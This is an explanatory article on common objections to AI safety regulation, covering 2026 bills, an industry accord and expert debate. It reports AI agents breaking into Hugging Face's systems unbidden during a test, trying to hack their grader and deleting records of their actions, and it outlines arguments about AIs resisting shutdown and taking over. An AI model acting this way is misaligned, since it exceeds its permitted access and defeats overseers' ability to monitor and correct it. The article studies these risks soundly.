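# Common Objections to AI Safety Regulation and How the Public Combines Them

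## What the rules would do and what the objections deny

AI safety regulation means binding rules that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These rules apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the few companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The term is narrower than "AI policy", which also covers disputes over data centres, copyright and children's use of chatbots, although politicians often discuss these issues and safety regulation in the same speech.

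Three objections come up nearly every time somebody proposes rules of this kind: that AI cannot cause serious harm, that human extinction from AI is not a credible risk, and that safety rules serve the companies that ask for them. People often treat them as one objection, but they concern different questions, and evidence that settles one can have no bearing on the others.

### The instruments

The mildest rules require developers to look for dangers and record what they find. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document how they built it, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models, those classed as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce any they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

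Several American states have written similar but narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits of large developers, so the public doesn't have to rely only on a company's own account of itself.

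Some proposed rules go beyond audits to licensing and the power to stop a release. As of early December 2026, no American federal law provides for either with frontier models, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, start a programme of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing scheme, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also allow CAISI, the federal government's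 AI testing centre, to limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues read that clause as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). "Regulation" therefore covers everything from a requirement to file a report to a permanent ban, and an objection that is strong against the ban may have very little force against the reporting requirement.

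The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows what the same measures look like without a law behind them. President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this single page on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
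- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

Much of that could have come from one of the bills, but the accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The first dates were set on 3 December, when, according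 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

### The argument, and where each objection strikes it

The case for regulation has three steps. Advanced AI could do severe harm. Companies under competition will not take enough care to prevent it, because a company that stops to test falls behind its rivals, while everyone shares the added safety. Government must therefore require that care. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes the second step about his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December about a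 scandal over chips and China, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why Congress had an obligation to pass laws.

The objection that AI cannot cause serious harm denies the first step. It is a claim about what AI systems can do, now or during the years a law would cover, and events can prove it wrong.

The dispute over extinction is about evidence and probability. The Indian Express reports that Huang rejects predictions of an AI apocalypse as insufficiently grounded in science, which is more a complaint about the quality of the evidence than a claim that an apocalypse is impossible. Only the catastrophe itself could prove him wrong outright, so people argue over how much weight to give theory, expert opinion and near misses.

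The objection that safety rules serve the companies is about who gains from the rules, so a person can hold it and still believe that AI is very dangerous. This outcome is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, wrote that "Protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture. Dorsey still supports independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, but he opposes restrictions that leave today's leading companies in control of the frontier.

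(There are other ways to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attacks the middle step of the argument: he says that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Trump's favourite argument is about cost, namely that a slower American industry would hand the lead to China. Neither depends on any of the three objections, though both often keep them company.)

### Serious harm and existential risk

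Serious harm here means large-scale death, injury, economic damage or loss of essential services, short of human extinction. SB 53, for example, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a future in which everyone survives but no human institution can ever again overrule AI systems.

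Fifty deaths and eight billion deaths differ by a factor of 160 million. They also differ in what can happen afterward. After a disaster that kills thousands, the survivors can investigate, sue and write a better law, which is how aviation got many of its rules. Waiting for an accident and learning from it is a grim but possible policy for serious harm. It can't work for extinction, because no one would be left to learn.

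Public statements often blur the line between catastrophe and extinction. The Associated Press reports that Amodei has said he sees a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", which could mean a ruined decade or the end of the species. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which are two quite different risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is explicit about extinction. He compares creating superintelligence to Russian roulette and says the companies are telling everyone that if they succeed, "there's a good chance that human life ends".

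The distinction also affects which rules make sense. Fear of a billion-dollar cyberattack could justify incident reports and a yearly audit, since those cost little compared with the damage. Justifying a permanent ban on superintelligence, however, requires believing that extinction or a permanent loss of control is a real possibility.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mistakenly describes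 a joint project of the two companies, but Hugging Face was the victim. The usual label, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", encourages this mistake.

The incident hurt no one, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal, so it falls well short of serious harm as defined above. But it does show that AI agents have attacked real outside systems without instructions to do so. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Amodei argues that a swarm with the same disregard for its instructions but greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has unusual access to the technology, but he offers this forecast as a worry and shows no calculation for it. Even if it came true exactly as described, the result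 would be serious harm but very far from extinction.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in September and bases its argument on that incident and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. Amodei says that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He wants to deliberately slow frontier AI development, not halt it, and calls this "pacing". He thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

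Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also notes that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

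Amodei's rivals mostly agreed, up to a point. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back while research continues at full speed is not really pacing in Amodei's sense, since part of his fear concerns what happens inside the companies. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's idea. Nadella backed "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Zuckerberg pushed back against an industry-wide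 slowdown, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, preferred to talk about enforceable standards, containment and independent evaluation.

Trump rejected this. He phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology summit and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the accord Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, and his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

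He rejects new limits but accepts some oversight. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release, and in October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

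### The position in December

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These majorities are comfortable but well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that there is interest in frontier safety rules in both parties, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

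The companies have meanwhile asked for more. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun work with its evaluators, and repeated that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Supporters of regulation see these proposals as admissions from the people best placed to know, while those who suspect regulatory capture see them as what the largest companies would be expected to want.

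Timing is a problem for both sides. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not bind anyone until mid-2028. The 6-to-12-month window in Amodei's botnet forecast ends before then, in September 2027.

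## The objection that AI cannot cause serious harm

People who make this objection usually give a reason why the damage will stay small, and few claim that AI can never cause harm on a large scale. They say that AI is a tool that does only what people tell it to do, that it lacks the intelligence, will or body to do much harm, that somebody can switch it off, that the physical world limits what software can do, or that existing law already covers the problem. Some of these reasons are much better than others. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combined the better ones in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is the strongest case for expecting limited damage.

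### A tool that does what people tell it

On this view, a program has no goals of its own, so any harm done with it traces back to a person, and the law should deal with that person. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said in 2017 that machines that learn are learning to achieve goals that people set, and "they don't get to change the goals". Arkoudas quotes Domingos in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* and applies the argument to policy, saying that we don't outlaw making knives, only using them to kill people.

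Even if Domingos is right that AI is a perfectly obedient tool, it would still obey someone who wants to shut down a hospital, so obedience alone doesn't limit the damage. Knives are also a convenient example for the objection. Governments license explosives because one person can do far more damage with them than with a knife, and the question is whether AI is more like a knife or an explosive.

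A second problem is that setting a goal doesn't determine how a system will pursue it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, explains that developers give a system a goal and an approximate description of what it must not do. This works well when the goal is easy to reach within the rules, but when it's hard, the system's search for a solution tends to turn up loopholes that satisfy the letter of the rules and violate their spirit, much as a good legal team does for a client.

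The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to be an example of this. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* relays OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. People had set the goal of doing well on that test, so Domingos's sentence could be literally true of these agents even though they broke in.

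After the incident, Fortune (2026) put the tool view to a new and better use. It objected to phrases like "going rogue" and "escape" because they suit the companies. If the public believes that agents act on their own, it won't hold anyone responsible for building them. That seems right, but it is a reason to hold developers to account, which is hard to reconcile with using the tool view to argue against regulating them.

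### Missing intelligence, will or body

Arkoudas lists many things people can do that AI systems can't. People learn from a handful of examples, draw general principles from them and keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a model stops learning when its training ends. Human learning also draws on emotions, social life and a body that moves through the world. Steven Pinker, whom Arkoudas quotes, complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an "all-powerful, wish-granting potion".

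Much of this may be true, though Arkoudas was writing in 2024 and the systems have changed a lot since. But the conclusion that AI cannot cause serious harm follows only if such harm requires humanlike intelligence, a will or a body, which it does not. Computer worms have none of the three, yet Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recall that the worms of the early internet caused billions of dollars in damage.

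Bengio's reply is more general. He grants that AI doesn't think the way people do, but calls this a distraction when discussing risk, because the risk depends on which problems a system can solve and what goals it pursues. A system can solve problems and pursue goals without being conscious.

The argument that AI cannot cause serious harm because it has no body is slightly stronger than the argument that it has no will, since some kinds of harm require physical action. But a person can perform that action. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments while people carry out the laboratory work. Other harms, such as an attack on a bank or a power company, can happen entirely over a network.

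### The off switch

People who take comfort in being able to switch off an AI assume that humans control the computers it runs on, will notice when something goes wrong, and can act before the damage is done. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most credible version of this idea. Their safeguards, borrowed from the engineering of hazardous systems, don't require a person to notice the problem and intervene. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker halts operations automatically once they cross a preset limit, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast.

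The Hugging Face incident supports the assumption about who controls the computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems. Their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, kept running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could in principle have stopped them at any time.

OpenAI didn't shut the agents off, because no human there knew about the attack. Hugging Face had noticed it but had no way to shut them off. It reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), and OpenAI revealed only later that the attackers were its own agents. Some of the agents also tried to delete records of what they had done, according to PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going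 rogue fuel calls for regulation*.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 that gave some warning of this. Participants had to handle a loss of control at an AI company under time pressure. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

Bengio also worries that AI systems might resist being turned off. An AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't finish the job if it isn't running. This argument remains mostly theoretical, and the July agents are weak evidence for it because hiding one's tracks is different from fighting a shutdown. A simpler problem is that a company can switch off only the models it runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and nobody can switch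 off all the copies.

### The physical world in the way

Making a biological weapon takes more than instructions. An attacker also has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and can't easily write down. Narayanan and Kapoor stress these steps in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say AI may lower the information barrier, but the other barriers remain.

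The argument holds to the extent that getting information was never the hard part of causing harm. That is plausible for a beginner working in a garage with a chatbot. The argument is weaker for people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. GovAI's researchers expect such experts to use AI agents to try out far more designs than they could before. The argument is also weak for cyberattacks, which require hardly any physical work.

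Narayanan and Kapoor also don't treat the obstacles as fixed. They want better screening of orders for synthetic biology, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps. Governments and suppliers would have to do this work, so citing the obstacles as a reason to do nothing contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

### Laws already on the books

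Arkoudas makes the best case that new rules would be redundant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already oversees the software that controls reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration software in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration software in medical devices. He supports this arrangement because each regulator knows what can go wrong in its own field, while a single regulator for "AI" would have to deal with everything from throwaway experiments to air traffic. He adds that ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI has. Product liability, under which manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, gives companies a reason to be careful where no regulator oversees them.

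Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this, and their example of self-driving cars supports it. Waymo had the strongest safety culture of the main American companies and pulled ahead. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also explain that this mechanism fails when harm is hard to trace to a product. After a car crash, it's fairly easy to say which product was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still can't agree on what harm social media recommendation algorithms have done, so those companies feel much less pressure. Liability works only when someone can trace the harm to a defendant who can pay for it. A cyberattack assembled from several models and many stolen passwords may not be traceable in this way, and no defendant could pay for a sufficiently large disaster.

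Bengio objects that the profit incentive can conflict with public safety. He cites fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide, which companies sold before regulators demanded proper tests, as cases where the law responded late. He also notes that legislation and treaties can take years or decades to put in place, so waiting until a gap is demonstrated means living with it for a long time.

Under existing law, Hugging Face could call the FBI about the July incident. But the regulators Arkoudas mentions oversee reactors, aircraft and medical devices, and none of them was responsible for an AI company's internal test. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish the details it did. Outsiders know as much as they do because OpenAI chose to let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, spend six days on the incident and publish a 91-page report.

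### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They claim that people can and should keep control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough.

Their argument about speed starts by separating capability from deployment. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products. Individuals start using the products and learn what they are good for. Organisations and laws change last, and most slowly, to take full advantage. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and they took about 40 years to redesign whole factories around electricity. Each stage can only go so fast, and a more capable model doesn't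 remove the limits on the later stages.

They think the limits are tightest where mistakes do the most harm. When they and their colleagues looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk scores, they found that most relied on decades-old statistics and none used modern methods. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is sensible. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help spot sepsis before the doctor does.

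The argument about safety is largely separate. The two say in a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a person can coherently accept one argument and reject the other. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them good values. Organisations can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, limit its access to what the task requires (security engineers call this "least privilege") and make its actions reversible. They will also build up trust gradually. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important.

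They would put the main defences against deliberate misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work no matter who wrote the message.

It's worth being clear about how much regulation this leaves standing. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements and audits, and say that regulation should fill the gaps that market forces leave. What they oppose is "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful models out of most people's hands through licensing and similar controls, because they think it concentrates power and gives a false sense of security. So the strongest version of this objection is quite compatible with California's SB 53 and hard to square with a licensing bill like the MONITOR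 Act. (They also leave military AI out of their analysis altogether, which is a large exclusion.)

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took up the essay's central question, whether AI is normal. He accepted the account of slow economic change, but he thought cyber and biological risks might justify the government in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

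Their answer in May 2026 clarifies that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption therefore protects people from accidents in hospitals and banks that are wary of AI, but not from a criminal who downloads a model. Their case on misuse depends entirely on whether new capabilities help defenders at least as much as attackers.

They base their optimism about that on history. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman speed for years. Anyone could download them, but they were used mainly by defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. When self-spreading malware was new, it completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They accept that AI might do the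 same again, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. They also say that the federal government has done little of the defensive work they recommend.

Narayanan returned to the subject in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about 24 months, while their reliability, which includes consistency and avoiding unrecoverable mistakes, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improving AI, though he doubts that this would have the sudden effects people expect.

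Low reliability is a good reason for a hospital to hold back from using AI, but it is little comfort about attackers, who can tolerate failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in even though most of what they tried failed.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence that the physical world limits the harm AI can do comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Nobody taught either group any biology, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

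The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This one-person difference is not statistically significant.

That result is striking because the same generation of models had done well on tests outside the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. In the laboratory this advantage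 mostly disappeared. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching somebody handle cells seems to teach things that a written explanation doesn't.

The trial is weaker evidence than people sometimes take it to be, though. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled people's odds of success.

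There are some signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

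The trial also used old models, those available between June and August 2025, with the safety classifiers off, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it probably overstates how well a would-be attacker would do. It also tested only beginners, while *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first.

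The result supports a fairly narrow claim, that AI in mid-2025 did not give many beginners the ability to make a virus.

### Agents in other people's systems

The evidence against this objection comes from computer networks, where an AI doesn't need a body to cause harm. Developers run cybersecurity evaluations to find out what their models can break into, and they are supposed to run them in sealed environments. The unplanned break-in at Hugging Face, a real company, began as one of these evaluations.

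Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarised by the security firm Recorded Future, covers roughly 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents combined stolen passwords with "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers didn't know about, and gained administrative access to internal and production systems. They also read some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, datasets or software, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

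The reconstruction shows that agents can find and combine weaknesses in a real company's systems, which a benchmark score alone would not establish. PBS reports similar events involving agents from Anthropic and Meta, so OpenAI's case was not an isolated one.

None of this amounted to serious harm, and getting into Hugging Face doesn't show that the agents could have shut down a power grid, where the equipment and defences are different and a break-in is only the beginning of an attack. The small damage doesn't prove that there is a natural limit, either. The agents were after an advantage on a test and did about as much damage as that required, so the incident doesn't show how much they could have done with a destructive goal.

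The episode partly supports and partly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The remedy seems consistent with their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that agents need defined boundaries, access controls, logging and monitoring, and does not conclude that they are inherently uncontrollable.

But the two also hold that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and that systems must prove themselves in harmless settings before anyone gives them access to important ones. In this case, the trouble started in a test, which was supposed to be the harmless setting. OpenAI hadn't deployed these agents to do anything at Hugging Face, and nobody gave them access, but they took it anyway. This happened even though OpenAI had every reason to know about the principle of least privilege.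 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the incident was predictable, and in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) she calls it evidence of a "huge blind spot in AI policy".

### Whether safeguards adapt in time

By the end of 2026, the better-informed people on both sides agree that AI agents can break into real systems and that they haven't caused a disaster by doing it so far. They disagree about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use the same capabilities to find and repair weaknesses, as they did with earlier tools, keeping the damage within the range that societies already cope with. Their critics expect attackers to use some capability to do large-scale damage before the repairs are finished, because attackers need only one weakness and many schools and hospitals have hardly anyone to make repairs.

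For cyberattacks, an answer may come fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. If they are right, ordinary criminals should be able to get something like the July agents by early 2027. It would be strong evidence for the objection if attacks then multiplied but losses at hospitals, utilities and small firms stayed close to those of previous years, and defenders repaired flaws faster than before. The evidence would grow stronger if this pattern held with each new generation of models. But if a single attack killed dozens of people or cost more than a billion dollars, and investigators found that the victim had taken ordinary precautions and that AI did work the attackers couldn't have done without it, the objection would be wrong about cyberattacks, though it might still hold for biology.

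Biology needs a different test, which researchers can run without waiting for an attack. They could repeat the trial with current models and many more participants, including people who already have laboratory training. If AI did not help the trained participants either, the physical obstacles would seem hard to overcome even with AI. If it helped them complete work they could not do before, governments would have to rely on screening and tracking to stop an attack.

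Both tests have a practical weakness because they depend on someone collecting the results. A year with few reported break-ins supports the objection only if companies report the ones they find, and in July the public learned the details of one because OpenAI decided to release them.

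## The objection that extinction from AI is not a credible risk

Someone who expects AI to cause deadly cyberattacks can still think human extinction from AI is far-fetched. The extinction claim became prominent in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Its single sentence calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction.

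In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That month, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports.

### The missing path

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has complained since 2023 that nobody can tell him how AI would cause human extinction. He says the arguments he hears seem to amount to "it could happen", and that he can't prove it won't, any more than he can prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable,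 or they start to resemble religious ones.

Extinction is also very hard to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe that kills billions isn't extinction if anyone survives. A process that wrecked every government and economy on Earth would need another way to kill the survivors, including those on remote islands and in submarines.

People who believe in the risk do have an outline. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out in roughly these steps:

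- People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do, so its goal will differ somewhat from theirs.
- The AI has reason to gather resources as well as to avoid shutdown.
- An AI that can improve itself may become far more capable than people in a short time.
- When its makers notice the problem and try to correct it, the AI resists, and by then they can't win.

This explains how people might lose control, but not how they would die. The usual suggestion is an engineered disease. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that it could do the work itself in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, was unconvinced. He compared the task to building with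 Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the structure collapse, and said that drug design would be very easy if biology worked any other way.

Bengio adds that armies seldom use germs because the disease could spread to their own side, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity wouldn't have that worry. This may explain why an AI would choose germs, but it doesn't answer Xing's doubt about whether they would work.

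A common reply to Ng is that he is asking for too much, because someone playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy is reasonable once a vastly superior AI exists, but Ng doubts that one will, and intelligence may be less of an advantage in the physical world than in chess. The analogy also gives Khlaaf nothing to test. The earlier steps in the argument are easier to check, since researchers can measure how often models ignore their instructions, whether they resist shutdown and how much AI research they can do unaided. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for the step about unintended behaviour, but almost none for the step about killing everyone.

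Ng's objection is much weaker against the other kind of existential risk, a permanent loss of control, because that doesn't require a plague. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the L.A. Times that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy. This process doesn't have to involve anything that looks like an attack. The hard part is showing that the loss would be permanent, since people have often taken power back from institutions that seemed immovable.

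### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Large language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text. LeCun argues that this doesn't give them a dependable model of the physical world or the ability to plan by working out the consequences of their actions, and that their errors tend to accumulate over a long answer. He therefore expects them to fall short of human-level intelligence however large they become. He left Meta to work on systems that learn "world models" from video and other sensory data. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and thinks engineers can build goals and limits into these newer systems.

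Many researchers share his doubt about language models. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite a survey of 475 members of the field's main American association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 69.6% of them thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

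Bengio agrees that new breakthroughs may be necessary, but he doesn't find this reassuring because nobody knows when they will come. He also thinks an AI wouldn't need every human ability to become dangerous. If it matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and they might make the remaining breakthroughs.

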